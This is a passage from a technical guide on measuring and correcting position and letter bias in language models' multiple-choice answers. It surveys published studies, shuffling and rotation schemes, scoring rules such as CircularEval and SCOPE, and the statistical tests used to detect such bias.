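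These measures are related. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show that when every option stands at every letter equally often, a question with a stable answer adds one choice to each letter. Only the flipping questions can make the counts uneven. It follows that

standard deviation of letter shares = flip rate × standard deviation of letter shares among flipping questions

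In the example, the 60 flipping questions account for 240 answers, of which 40% fall on A, 25% on B, 20% on C and 15% on D. The standard deviation of those shares is 9.4 points. Multiplying it by 0.30, the share of questions that flip, gives 2.8 points, which is also the standard deviation over all 800 answers. A model that flips half as often but leans twice as strongly towards A would get the same 2.8, so Ok and colleagues recommend reporting the two factors separately, along with accuracy.

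Choi and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B chose D too often and Bloomz, an older multilingual model, chose A too often. Both preferences were stronger on the questions the models got wrong. An accurate model can therefore look unbiased on an easy test because it rarely has to guess.

None of these measures separates position bias from label bias while the letters always run in order from A to D. If the evaluator shuffles the letters, they can calculate every measure twice, grouping the answers first by position and then by letter.

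### The first large gaps

In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on five sets of questions. They reported that reordering the options could change accuracy by about 13 to 75 points. They raised the upper figure to 85 in the published version (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2024).

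Those numbers are much larger than a position gap would be because the researchers, knowing the answer, searched separately for an order that made the model right and an order that made it wrong on each question. Their gap is the difference between the two resulting accuracies. In the invented example, the position gap is 15 points, but their gap could reach 30, because the model answers 60% of the questions correctly in every order and up to 90% correctly in at least one.

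A model can show a large gap of this kind without preferring any position. The figure near 75 comes from InstructGPT on logic puzzles with three options. A model that guessed at random on such questions in all six option orders would be right at least once on 91% of them and right all six times on 0.1%, a gap of 91 points. The early figures are best read as evidence that the models were often unsure.

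Pezeshkpour and Hruschka similarly conjectured that the answer changes when a model is uncertain between its two or three best options and their positions then determine which it picks. One of their unstable questions, about what most items in shops are even when they are on sale, has both "overpriced" and "expensive" as options. More than 60% of the questions that were unstable for GPT-4 were also unstable for InstructGPT, which suggests that the questions themselves are partly responsible. When asked whether more than one option was highly probable, the models answered yes for over 94% of the unstable questions, but this is hard to interpret without the same figure for stable questions.

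The effect was usually largest when one of the two leading options came first and the other last, and smallest when they were next to each other near the top of the list.

### Moving every key to one letter

The two researchers attributed the effect to position, but they had left the option letters in place, so the letters could also have caused it. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two explanations. They tested 20 models on MMLU, ARC and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning.

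They began by moving every question's correct answer to A, then to B, and so on. Their main experiments used no worked examples, so the models had no pattern to copy. The table shows accuracy on MMLU in per cent.

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D | Position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 | 27.0 |
| Falcon Instruct 40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 | 30.8 |
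| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 | 13.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 | 7.1 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was 14 points ahead of LLaMA 30B with the answers in their original order, but 3 points behind when every correct answer was at A. On 1,000 questions with 250 correct answers at each letter, LLaMA 30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%, which gives a chi-square value of about 76.

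The preferred letter differed between models, even between sizes within the same family, but was fairly stable across subjects for a single model. LLaMA 30B leaned towards A and B on all three benchmarks, and GPT-3.5 Turbo usually leaned towards B and C.

Zheng and colleagues then used the first two changes in the table of manipulations. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation of recall was 5.5 points in the ordinary format. Shuffling the letters, so that B could stand beside any option, lowered it only to 5.1, while removing the letters and having the model write out its choice lowered it to 1.0. Both results suggest that the letters are the main cause. The researchers concluded that models start with a higher probability for some letters, whatever the options are, and that position bias exists but is irregular.

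Other models fit this account less well. Removing the letters lowered the figure only from 8.5 to 7.0 for LLaMA 30B, and raised it from 7.5 to 9.6 for Llama 2 13B. In Llama 2 13B, the preferences for a letter and for a position may have partly cancelled each other out.

The experiment also changed the form of the reply along with the labels. Without letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write out an option, and for the open models the researchers compared the probabilities of the full option texts. The drop from 5.5 to 1.0 therefore reflects both changes. Removing the letters also lowered the 20 models' accuracy on MMLU by an average of 2.1 points.

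Instructions did not help much. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias raised the standard deviation from 5.5 to 6.1. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered it to 4.5.

### PriDe, a correction for favourite letters

If a model has a fixed preference for certain letters, an evaluator can estimate it and divide it out. Zheng and colleagues call their method for this PriDe. It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the product of two things:

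P(letter) ∝ preference for the letter × belief in the option at that letter

The method has four steps.

1. Take a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, and ask each one in every cyclic rotation, so that each option stands at each letter once.
2. For each letter, average the logarithm of its probability over the rotations. Every option has stood at every letter, so the beliefs add the same amount to each average, and the differences between the averages come from the letters. Exponentiating the averages and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the preference on that question.
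3. Average these preferences over the sample.
4. Ask each remaining question once, divide the probability of each letter by the average preference, and choose the letter with the highest result.

Suppose a question from the invented pool has only two options, the key and "praises the user's work more than it deserves". The model favours A over B by 2 to 1, and the key over the distractor by 3 to 2. With the key at A, the odds for A are 2 × 3/2, or 3 to 1, so A gets 75% and the model is right. With the key at B, the odds for A are 2 × 2/3, or 4 to 3, so A still gets 57% and the model is wrong.

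In step 2, averaging the logarithms amounts to taking a geometric mean. For A it is √(0.75 × 0.57) = 0.65, and for B it is √(0.25 × 0.43) = 0.33, which recovers the 2 to 1 preference. Dividing the second set of probabilities by 2/3 and 1/3 and rescaling leaves A with 40% and B with 60%, so the model now chooses the key.

With four options and a 5% sample, the method takes 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 = 1.15 times as much compute as an ordinary run. On ARC, it lowered the standard deviation of recall by an average of 5.6 points and raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Averaging over all four rotations of every question lowered the standard deviation by 8.6 points and raised accuracy by 5.7, but took four times as much compute as an ordinary run.

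The correction can do harm when there is little to correct. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, it raised the standard deviation from 4.1 to 5.7. Five percent of the invented pool would be only ten transcripts, too few for a reliable estimate. The method also needs the probability of each letter. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not provide these probabilities, so the researchers sampled 100 answers to each prompt. Because the letters stay in their usual order, PriDe's estimated preference combines label bias with position bias, and it corrects for both without separating them.

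Ok and colleagues tested corrections of this kind on 41 open-weight models and 12 benchmarks. The corrections spread the answers to flipping questions more evenly across the letters but hardly changed how many questions flipped. One would expect this, because subtracting the same preference everywhere removes the average lean but leaves the model as unsure as before.

### Identical options

An evaluator can separate position bias from label bias more directly by offering identical options. In the invented pool, the evaluator could print "agrees with whatever opinion the user states" four times and assign the four letters to the positions at random. The text favours no option, so a model without biases would choose each position and each letter 25% of the time.

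*Maya a1* reports this experiment for Laya, a small model that scores all the options in one pass instead of writing an answer. With twelve identical options, the average probability was 18% in the highest-scoring position and 4% in the lowest, compared with 8.3% for an even spread. Grouping the same results by letter showed a second, smaller bias. An even spread would require moving 22% of the probability between positions, or 12.5% between letters. With three options, both figures were about 6%.

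One version of the model processes the options in parallel, so it has no information about which comes first. With twelve identical options, the share of probability that would have to move between positions to make them all equally likely fell to 2%, but the share that would have to move between letters was still 6%. The letter preference remained when the position preference was nearly gone, which is good evidence that the two are separate.

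The experiment with identical options does not predict how often answers change on real questions. Training on shuffled options lowered the flip rate to 7.2%, against 11.4% for the control trained without shuffling. But on the twelve identical options, the shuffled version was more biased. Its most likely position was 2.2 times as probable as its least likely, compared with 1.4 times for the control. Identical options measure how a model chooses when the text provides no basis for choosing, and the text of most real questions provides some.

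Laya also differs from the chat models that most evaluators test. A chat model might reply that all four options are the same. The evaluator would then have to read the letter probabilities or insist that the model choose one.

### Questions made of random words

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, removed the meaning from the questions as well. A program generated 1,000 questions, each a string of 5 to 20 random words followed by four options of one to six random words, and marked one option correct at random. Accuracy should therefore be 25%.

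The researchers put five worked examples of the same kind before each question. In each run, they moved the correct answer to the same letter in every question and example. When that letter was B, the prompt contained five examples with the answer B, followed by a question whose answer was also B. A model that copied the pattern would score 100%.

The test used two formats. In the ordinary one, the options are labelled with letters and the model replies with a letter. In the new one, every option is labelled with a dash and the model must repeat its chosen option in full. A small embedding model then compares the reply with each option, and the option with the highest cosine similarity counts as the answer. The table gives average accuracy on random words, except in the last column, which covers five real benchmarks. That column divides the variation in accuracy between runs with dashes by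 the variation with letters, so a value below 1 means that accuracy varied less with dashes.

| Model | Random words, letters | Random words, dashes | Variance ratio on real benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95% | 54% | 0.18 |
| Nemotron Cascade 8B | 95% | 49% | 0.43 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 89% | 37% | 0.07 |
| Qwen3 14B | 81% | 36% | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek R1 0528 Qwen3 | 73% | 29% | 0.08 |
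| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen | 69% | 27% | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 8B | 67% | 33% | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57% | 29% | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 30B | 54% | 29% | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 38% | 0.96 |
| Phi-4 | 50% | 31% | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 27% | 0.63 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 40% | 30% | 0.56 |

GPT-OSS referred to the worked examples' answers in its reasoning. Qwen3 8B did not mention them, but its accuracy was still far above chance. The usual measures would not detect this. GPT-OSS scored between 92% and 97% whichever letter was marked correct, a position gap of 5 points, even though its answers did not depend on the text. A model that always copied the answers would also have a flip rate of zero, because it would pick the "correct" option in every run.

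To confirm that the models were copying, we would need a run with the correct answers spread evenly over the letters, where the examples are no help. The paper's text reports about 25% accuracy for such a run, but its detailed table gives 34% to 99%. The averages in that table are correct only if each model had four runs, one for each letter, so the column for the original order probably holds one of those runs by mistake.

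Nowak and colleagues also tried the two mixed formats, options marked with dashes but answered with a letter, and options marked with letters but answered in full. The form of the reply had a larger effect than the labels. The earlier experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo removed the letters and changed the form of the reply at the same time, so some of the apparent label bias may have been an effect of replying with a letter. However, the two studies used different models and prompts, and nobody seems to have repeated the original experiment in all four formats.

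### Results on real benchmarks

Nowak and colleagues ran both formats twice on CommonsenseQA, once moving the keys of the worked examples along with the test keys and once leaving the examples unchanged. Comparing the two gives an estimate of how much of the variation comes from copying. The next table shows the difference between each model's best and worst runs, averaged over the 13 models.

| Format | Examples move with the test keys | Examples unchanged |
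|---|---|---|
| Letters, reply with a letter | 10.7 points | 7.5 points |
| Dashes, reply in full | 3.4 points | 3.5 points |

For some models, copying explains most of the variation. With letters, Nemotron 3 Nano ranged from 64% to 94% when the worked examples moved and from 71% to 78% when they didn't. An evaluator who moves keys to measure position bias should therefore leave the worked examples unchanged or use none. The new format roughly halved the remaining 7.5 points. Some of the last 3.5 points must be noise, because the models sampled their answers at random.

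Scores on this benchmark became steadier without becoming lower. In the original order, the 13 models averaged 73.5% with letters and 74.0% with dashes. One of the models needed about 3% more computing time.

Across all five benchmarks, the variance fell to about a third of its former value. It fell most on CommonsenseQA, to 0.11. On GPQA, where the worked examples stayed the same throughout, it fell to 0.49 overall and decreased for 9 of the 13 models. The ratio of new to old variance can mislead when both are tiny. For Qwen3 14B on ARC, it was 2.8, even though accuracy varied by less than one point in both formats.

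On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, the ratio was 0.99, so the new format brought no improvement on average. With either format, most models did best when the options were in their original order. Phi-4 scored 58% in that order with letters but averaged 43% over all the runs. Nowak and colleagues attribute this to position bias. It is still unclear why moving every correct answer to the same letter, including in the examples, raised scores on CommonsenseQA but lowered them on MMLU-Pro.

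The researchers acknowledge that the format does not correct position bias. Options listed with dashes still have an order, and a model can learn from the examples that the answer is always the second one. This may be why GPT-OSS still scored 54% on random words. The experiments cover only open-weight models with up to about 30 billion parameters, and the instructions were in English even when the questions were in other languages.

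Matching replies to options by embedding is riskier when the distractors come from a similarity search. The choice of embedding model made little difference in the researchers' tests on CommonsenseQA, but its options are mostly short and distinct, while those in the invented pool are close together by design. If one of them is "disagrees with whatever opinion the user states" and the model paraphrases the key instead of copying it, the reply may be closer to this opposite than to the key, as Frias found with negated sentences. Checking first for an exact copy of an option, and using embeddings only when there is none, avoids most of these errors.

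## Shuffling answer positions and what it corrects

Language models now write many multiple-choice questions, and they place the correct answers unevenly. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had ten models write four-option questions on school subjects and news articles. An even spread would put 25% of the correct answers in each position. The share in the first position ranged from 11.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 47.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, and nearly every model put too few in the last. Chance could not plausibly explain the uneven placement for any of the ten models.

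The preferred position also depended on the subject. In mathematics, most models tended to put the key at A. A test-taker that guesses A would look better at mathematics than it is, even if the keys were spread evenly across the whole test.

Removing the letters from the options moved more keys to the front for nine of the ten models. The table shows five of them.

| Model writing the questions | Keys in first position, with letters | Keys in first position, without letters |
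|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.9% | 56.8% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 19.9% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.2% | 10.8% |

Tang and colleagues also tried telling the models to spread the correct answers evenly across positions. This worked well for DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 3 Pro on some tasks, but smaller models still had trouble. Shuffling the options with a few lines of code works better, takes almost no computation, and also breaks any link between the correct answer's position and the content of the question.

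### A simple model of guessing

Suppose a test-taker knows the answer to a share p of the questions. On the rest it picks position j with probability b_j, whatever the options say. With every key at position j, its expected accuracy is

p + (1 − p) b_j

Suppose p is 0.6 and the test-taker favours the early positions, with b = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). It scores 76% when every correct answer is at A, 72% at B, 68% at C and 64% at D, a position gap of 12 points.

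With a quarter of the keys at each letter, the test-taker with preferences b scores 70%, the same as one that knows just as much but guesses evenly. The preferences in b always add up to 1, so they average 0.25 over the four positions, and balanced keys give every guesser an expected 25% on the questions it guesses. If a question-writing model had put 48% of the keys at A, 25% at B, 17% at C and 10% at D, the test-taker with preferences b would score 72.4%.

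A random shuffle rarely gives exactly equal numbers of keys at each letter. The standard deviation of the resulting error is

(1 − p) × (standard deviation of b) / √n

for n questions. The standard deviation of b is 0.112 here, so with 1,000 questions the error is 0.4 × 0.112 / √1000, or about 0.14 percentage points.

| Questions | Error from one random placement of the keys | Ordinary sampling error of the score |
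|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.63 points | 6.5 points |
| 200 | 0.32 points | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 0.14 points | 1.4 points |

The last column is the standard error from the limited number of questions, and it is about ten times the placement error in every row. Even a test-taker that always guessed A would have a placement error of only 0.55 points on 1,000 questions. The placement error is slightly larger when comparing two models. If one has the preferences above and the other has the reverse, using the same shuffle for both leaves an error of about 0.28 points in the difference between their scores.

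A single shuffle is therefore enough for the overall score on a large test. Repeated shuffles are mainly useful for exposing the bias, which a single balanced score does not show. They also help with small tests and single questions. On a question it cannot answer, the test-taker above is right 40% of the time with the key at A and 10% of the time with the key at D, so a single response is weak evidence of whether it can answer the question.

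### From one shuffle to all orderings

| Scheme | Runs per question, four options | Runs per question, ten options | Answers needed for 200 four-option questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seeded shuffle | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| Balanced placement | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| Cyclic rotation | 4 | 10 | 800 |
| Ten random shuffles | 10 | 10 | 2,000 |
| All orderings | 24 | 3,628,800 | 4,800 |

Balanced placement takes no more work than a plain shuffle and removes the error caused by unequal numbers of keys at each letter. For the invented pool, the program makes a list with 50 copies of each letter, shuffles it with a fixed seed, and gives each question the next letter. It puts the key at that letter and randomly assigns the distractors to the other positions. A regular pattern such as A, B, C, D, A, B would also be balanced, but a model that sees several questions in one prompt could detect the pattern. If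 the test covers several subjects, the program should balance the keys within each subject.

Questions with numerical options need different treatment, because exam guides recommend listing numbers in order. If the key's rank is random, as suggested earlier for counting questions, the evaluator can sort the options, and the key's position will be as random as after a shuffle.

Cyclic rotation is common in current work. Huang, Long and colleagues (2026) used it in *SciHorizon-Gene* when testing models' knowledge of human genes. Their sample of 2,710 questions, some of which have no options to rotate, became 9,010 prompts for each of 27 models.

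One drawback of rotation is that it keeps the options in the same circular order. If "praises the user's work more than it deserves" comes directly after the key, it follows the key in three of the four rotations. A model that rates the two about equally and picks whichever comes first will be right in those three rotations. If the distractor comes directly before the key, the same model will be right in only one.

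Another set of four orders avoids this. If the options are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the orders are 1-2-4-3, 2-3-1-4, 3-4-2-1 and 4-1-3-2. Each option appears in each position once, and in every pair of options, each comes before the other twice. Statisticians call this a balanced Latin square.

Random shuffles are less efficient, since four of them put the key at each of the four letters once only 9% of the time. But they sample every kind of arrangement, so they also cover effects of neighbouring options that nobody thought to balance.

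Running all 24 orderings of four options is practical for 200 questions, but ten options have more than 3.6 million orderings, too many to run. MMLU, with nearly 14,000 four-option questions, would need about 336,000 prompts per model. In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) considered this inefficient and used two random shuffles instead.

### What averaging cannot repair

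In the simple model, position matters only when the test-taker doesn't know the answer. Real models can also lose answers they know. Suppose the test-taker ignores what it knows on a tenth of the questions it could answer, and picks by position there too. With balanced keys, its accuracy is

0.6 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25) + 0.4 × 0.25 = 65.5%

The bias now lowers the score by 4.5 points. Averaging over four rotations, or over all 24 orderings, still gives 65.5%, because averaging only makes the score independent of where the keys are placed. Someone who will use the model on lists in arbitrary order should expect 65.5%, but that figure underestimates how many of the transcripts the model can interpret.

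Recovering answers lost to position bias requires combining the model's choices on each question before scoring them. A vote over several orders will usually restore the lost answer if the model only occasionally defaults to one position. But if it picks A on that question every time, four rotations give each option one vote, and the tie can't identify the lost answer.

The letter probabilities may still identify the key when a vote does not. In the earlier example of a model that favoured A by 2 to 1, the key got 75% at A and 43% at B. The model chose A both times, so a vote is tied, but the key's average probability is 59%, so averaging selects the key. PriDe uses the same information with less computation.

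### Three ways to combine the runs

An evaluator who has four answers to each question can average their correctness, take the option with the most votes, or give credit only if all four are right, as worst accuracy does. The table shows the expected score for five kinds of question, with ties in the vote broken at random.

| What the model does on the question | Mean accuracy | Majority vote | All four right |
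|---|---|---|---|
| picks the key every time | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| picks the key in three of the four orders | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| always picks position A | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| guesses afresh each time, with the preferences in b | 25% | 25% | 0.2% |
| guesses an option once and sticks to it | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Majority voting doesn't help with pure guesses, and otherwise it amplifies the model's existing tendency. A vote over three independent answers raises accuracy from 70% to 78% on a question the model usually gets right, but lowers it from 30% to 22% on one where a distractor often leads the model to the wrong answer. The score also describes the model together with the voting procedure, which few users will run.

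The strictest rule became popular through tests of models that read images. In *MMBench*, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023) call it CircularEval and apply it to the cyclic rotations of each question's answer options. They chose it because lucky guesses narrow the differences between models and because some models favour particular letters. *MMBench* is still used with this rule, for example in *Learning from Another Angle* (2026).

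Most scores fell sharply. GPT-4V dropped from 85.1% on one run to 74.3%, and OpenFlamingo v2, a weak early model, dropped from 36.7% to 2.6%. One LLaVA model's lead over a smaller version grew from 2.1 to 4.7 points.

In the simple model, CircularEval comes close to measuring knowledge directly. A guess is right in all four rotations with probability 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1, so the test-taker scores 60.1%, close to its p of 60%. But this assumes that guesses change with the order of the options. A test-taker that settles on one plausible option picks it in every rotation, and if that option happens to be the key, the lucky guess scores the same as knowledge. Such guesses are probably common when the distractors are as close as those in the invented pool.

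The rule also scores a question missed in one run the same as a question missed in every run. A model that is right 90% of the time on every question, independently in each run, scores 66% with four options, because it has to be right four times, and 48% with seven options, because it has to be right seven times. *MangaUB* (2024), a test on Japanese comics with up to seven options, therefore adds a majority vote for questions with more than four options and counts ties as wrong.

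Under CircularEval, the score expected from guessing depends on the number of options and on whether the model guesses again each time the options are rotated. A model that picks uniformly at random each time succeeds on 25% of questions with two options, 3.7% with three and 0.4% with four, while a model that guesses once and keeps the same answer succeeds on 50%, 33% and 25%. Scores from questions with different numbers of options are therefore hard to compare.

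Refusals and unreadable answers also lower the score more, since one is enough to fail a question. GPT-4V declined to answer in 1.8% of the runs, mostly when asked to identify a celebrity. Counting every refused question as correct would have raised its score on the hidden part of the test from 74.3% to 76.2%.

Liu and colleagues save computing time by no longer rerunning a question after the first wrong answer. A model that guesses evenly among the options then needs an average of 1.33 runs per guessed question instead of 4. However, an evaluator would need the skipped runs to calculate the position gap or the flip rate.

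Reporting several of these scores together is more informative. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) gives all three columns below for tests of spatial reasoning and related abilities.

| Model and test | One order | Mean over rotations | All rotations right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on Core Cognition | 86.6% | 87.9% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5 on MMSI | 41.9% | 41.4% | 26.1% |
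| GPT-5 nano on MMSI | 31.3% | 29.2% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 nano on SITE | 71.0% | 61.5% | 48.0% |

On MMSI, the original order neither helped nor hurt GPT-5, yet more than a third of its average score came from questions it got right only in some rotations. In the last row, by contrast, GPT-5 nano lost 9.5 points on SITE from averaging over rotations alone. A drop in that average suggests that the original order favoured the model, because lucky guesses are just as frequent in the average as in the original run. The researchers instead attribute large drops in either of the last two columns to lucky guesses in the original run.

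For the invented pool, four balanced orders and 800 answers are enough to report the mean accuracy, the accuracy at each letter and the share of questions the model answers correctly in all four orders. The mean is the best main result because it has a known chance level and measures how accurate the model is when asked a question once.

### Four changed answers

*PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a system that uses Claude Sonnet 5 to answer questions about scientific papers. On the 50 multiple-choice questions of a hidden test, the system chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. Chauhan suspected a preference for D or for the last position. He had the model answer each question in two more orders, one reversed and one rotated, and took the majority answer, keeping the original if all three differed. Four answers changed, and accuracy rose from 84% to 92%.

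Accuracy rose from 84% to 92% on 50 questions, or from 42 correct answers to 46, so all four changes must have been corrections. A paired test still gives a p-value of 0.125, because four changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight by chance. On a development set of 41 questions, two more answers changed, both for the better, but Chauhan had used that set to decide whether to adopt the method. He acknowledges that six corrections are a weak basis for a claim about the mechanism.

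Much of the system's apparent preference for D came from the test's answer key. After the vote, the system still chose D for 20 of the 50 questions and got only four questions wrong, so D must be the correct answer to at least 16. An even spread would make D correct for 12 or 13.

Chauhan writes that all six corrections ran in the predicted direction. On the hidden test, however, the number of D answers fell by only two, so at most three of the four changes can have moved an answer away from D. Voting over three answers can also raise accuracy even when order has no effect. A control run with each question asked three times in the same order would have shown how much of the gain came from voting alone.

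### The shuffled MMLU of 2024

Gupta and colleagues ran ten open models on MMLU in its original order and in two random shuffles. They reported that accuracy fell for all ten, by 6% to 27% of the original score. But they counted a question as correct only if the model got it right both in the original order and after a shuffle. This score can't exceed the original accuracy, and it falls whenever a model guesses correctly in the original order but not after the shuffle.

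The simple model predicts how far it should fall. Suppose a model has no preference for any position and guesses afresh after the shuffle. If its original accuracy is a, the share of questions it gets right both times is

1 − 1.25 × (1 − a)

| Model | Original accuracy | Right both times | Predicted for an unbiased guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 80.3% | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 66.4% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
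| Yi 34B | 75.8% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 51.7% | 38.0% | 39.6% |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 54.7% | 39.8% | 43.4% |

The prediction is within four points for all ten models and almost exact for two. The results therefore show that the models' guesses changed with the order, but not that shuffling made MMLU harder. Average accuracy on the shuffled versions would show whether it did. The drops were largest in problem-solving subjects, such as high school mathematics, where the models were also less accurate and presumably guessed more.

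Gupta and colleagues suggest another cause, the loss of a logical order such as 0, 1, 2, 3. They report that more than 95% of the original questions listed their options in such an order. That figure is surprisingly high because many of the test's options are phrases with no natural order.

### Placing keys against the bias

Some evaluators put more of the correct answers in the positions the model is least likely to guess, rather than spreading them evenly. *SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) does this in four steps.

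1. They remove the letters and mark every option with the same dash.
2. They give the model 1,000 prompts without any content, each asking it to choose among random strings of letters. The share of choices at each position is their estimate of b.
3. For each question, they draw the key's position at random, with probabilities proportional to 1/b_j.
4. They embed the options, find the distractor most similar to the key, and tend to place it far from the key. Its probability of standing at a given place grows exponentially with the distance.

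With b = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), the values of 1/b_j are 2.5, 3.33, 5 and 10, which add up to 20.83. The key therefore goes to A 12% of the time, to B 16%, to C 24% and to D 48%. A guesser scores

0.4 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.1 × 0.48 = 19.2%

which is below the 25% that chance should give. The test-taker that knows 60% of the answers scores 67.7%, while an unbiased one with the same knowledge scores 70%.

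The definitions in *SCOPE* lead to the same result. Jeong and colleagues call the guesser's score the lucky-rate. They prove that it equals n divided by the sum of the 1/b_j, here 4/20.83 = 0.192, and that it never exceeds 1/n, which it reaches only if the model has no position bias. Their proof implies that the method gives different models different lucky-rates, although their abstract describes it as equalising them. Their measured values on MMLU range from 0.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 20.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ordinary balanced placement gives every model a lucky-rate of 25%, so it already achieves the stated aim without the inverse placement.

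They also subtract the lucky-rate from their main score to get what they call pure skill. In the simple model, subtraction alone isn't the right correction, because the score is p + (1 − p)ℓ, where ℓ is the lucky-rate. Solving for p gives (score − ℓ)/(1 − ℓ). For the test-taker above, that is (0.677 − 0.192)/0.808, or 60%. This correction works equally well with balanced keys, where ℓ is 25% and doesn't have to be estimated.

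The estimate from contentless prompts is a weak point because, as the experiment with identical options showed, a model's preference among empty options may not match its behaviour on real questions. If the model really favoured late positions, with b = (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), its guesses would score 30.8% under the placement above. A model that had learned where the keys tend to be could score 48% by always answering D. And because every model gets its own arrangement, no two models take quite the same test.

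The results of one preliminary experiment in *SCOPE* look like a scoring error. On MMLU, Claude 3 Haiku scored 67.6% in the ordinary format, 67.1% without letters and 64.6% with shuffled options. With both changes, it scored 23.8%, and three other models scored between 23% and 26%. Jeong and colleagues interpret these low scores as the models' actual knowledge once the cues are gone. But the SCOPE method also removes the letters and moves the options, and under it Claude 3 Haiku chose the correct answer in most of its five attempts on 341 of 500 questions. A program that shuffled the options without updating the answer key would produce scores near 25%.

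Moving the similar distractor away from the key had mixed effects. Claude 3 Haiku's rate of choosing that distractor fell from 42% to 33%, and its accuracy hardly changed. Llama 3 8B's rate rose from 39% to 44%, and its accuracy fell from 68% to 64%. The evidence doesn't support a general rule about spacing, and random placement of the distractors is easier to defend.

Placing correct answers against a model's position bias is more useful as a stress test. When the researchers put them in each model's least favoured positions, Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.0% to 53.3%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo lost only 2 points. These drops show how much an unlucky arrangement could lower each model's score, and they need no correction afterwards.

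SCOPE takes far fewer calls than voting. For eight models and 1,000 questions, each asked five times, an ordinary evaluation took 40,000 calls, SCOPE took 48,000, and a majority vote over ten random shuffles took 400,000.

### Shuffled copies are not new questions

Asking each of the 200 invented questions with its options in four different orders gives 800 answers. Treating these as 800 independent questions makes the result look far more precise than it is, because a model that can answer a question in one order can usually answer it in the others. The standard errors for the test-taker in the simple model are as follows.

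| Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|
| one run of 200 questions | 3.2 points |
| four rotations, wrongly treated as 800 independent questions | 1.6 points |
| four rotations, correctly calculated | 2.8 points |
| any number of shuffles of the same 200 questions | at least 2.6 points |

The evaluator calculates the standard error correctly by averaging the four results for each question and using the 200 averages as the data. After the first few shuffles, the score becomes more precise only if the evaluator adds new questions.

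To test whether accuracy depends on the key's position, the evaluator can count the questions that the model gets right under only one of two conditions, as in the earlier comparison of near and random distractors. If position has no effect, each of these questions is equally likely to favour either condition, so McNemar's test treats them like fair coin tosses.

The biased model in the earlier example answered 168 questions correctly with the key at A and 138 with the key at D. Suppose it answered 39 questions correctly only with the key at A and 9 only with the key at D. A fair coin tossed 48 times would split that unevenly far less than once in a thousand tries. The chi-square test on the letters chosen in a single run did not detect this bias.

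The evaluator has to choose the two positions in advance, because picking the best and worst after seeing the results exaggerates the difference. Cochran's Q, an extension of McNemar's test, compares all four positions at once. In the example, Q is at least 25, and the threshold for significance is 7.8.

Comparing the original order with a shuffled one is a much weaker check for position bias. If the original keys are already spread evenly, the test-taker in the simple model scores 70% on both versions despite its position gap of 12 points. To expose the bias, the evaluator has to move all the keys to one position and then to another.

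McNemar's test also misses instability that has no direction. If a model answers 30 questions correctly only when the correct answer is at A and another 30 only when it is at D, the test detects no difference, although the model's success depends on the order for 60 of 200 questions. The flip rate counts these changes, and running one order twice shows how much of the flip rate is random variation between runs.

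A result that isn't significant does not show that a model is free of bias, because a small test can easily miss bias. To make that claim, an evaluator needs an equivalence test. The evaluator first sets a margin within which a difference would be too small to matter, such as 2 points either way. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, which succeed if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside that margin.

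Suppose a model gets 5 of the 200 questions right only when the correct answer is at A, and another 5 only when it is at D. The observed difference is zero, but the interval runs from −2.6 to +2.6 points, so the evaluator can't claim equivalence within a margin of 2 points. With the same observed difference, that claim would require about 340 questions if 5% of them change between right and wrong, and about 2,000 if 30% do. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) used this margin on 1,037 law school admission questions but reported only significance tests for a set of 77.

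## How much position bias remains, and when hard distractors bring it out

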